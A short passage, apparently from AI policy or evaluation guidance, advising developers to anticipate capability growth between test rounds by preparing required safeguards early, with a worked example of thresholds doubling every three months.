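Developers should also allow for growth between tests. If thresholds could double every three months and the evaluator tests every six months, the next model's threshold could be four times as high. If a rule requires safeguards at 64 steps, the developer should therefore start preparing them once the upper end of the confidence bracket passes 16 steps.
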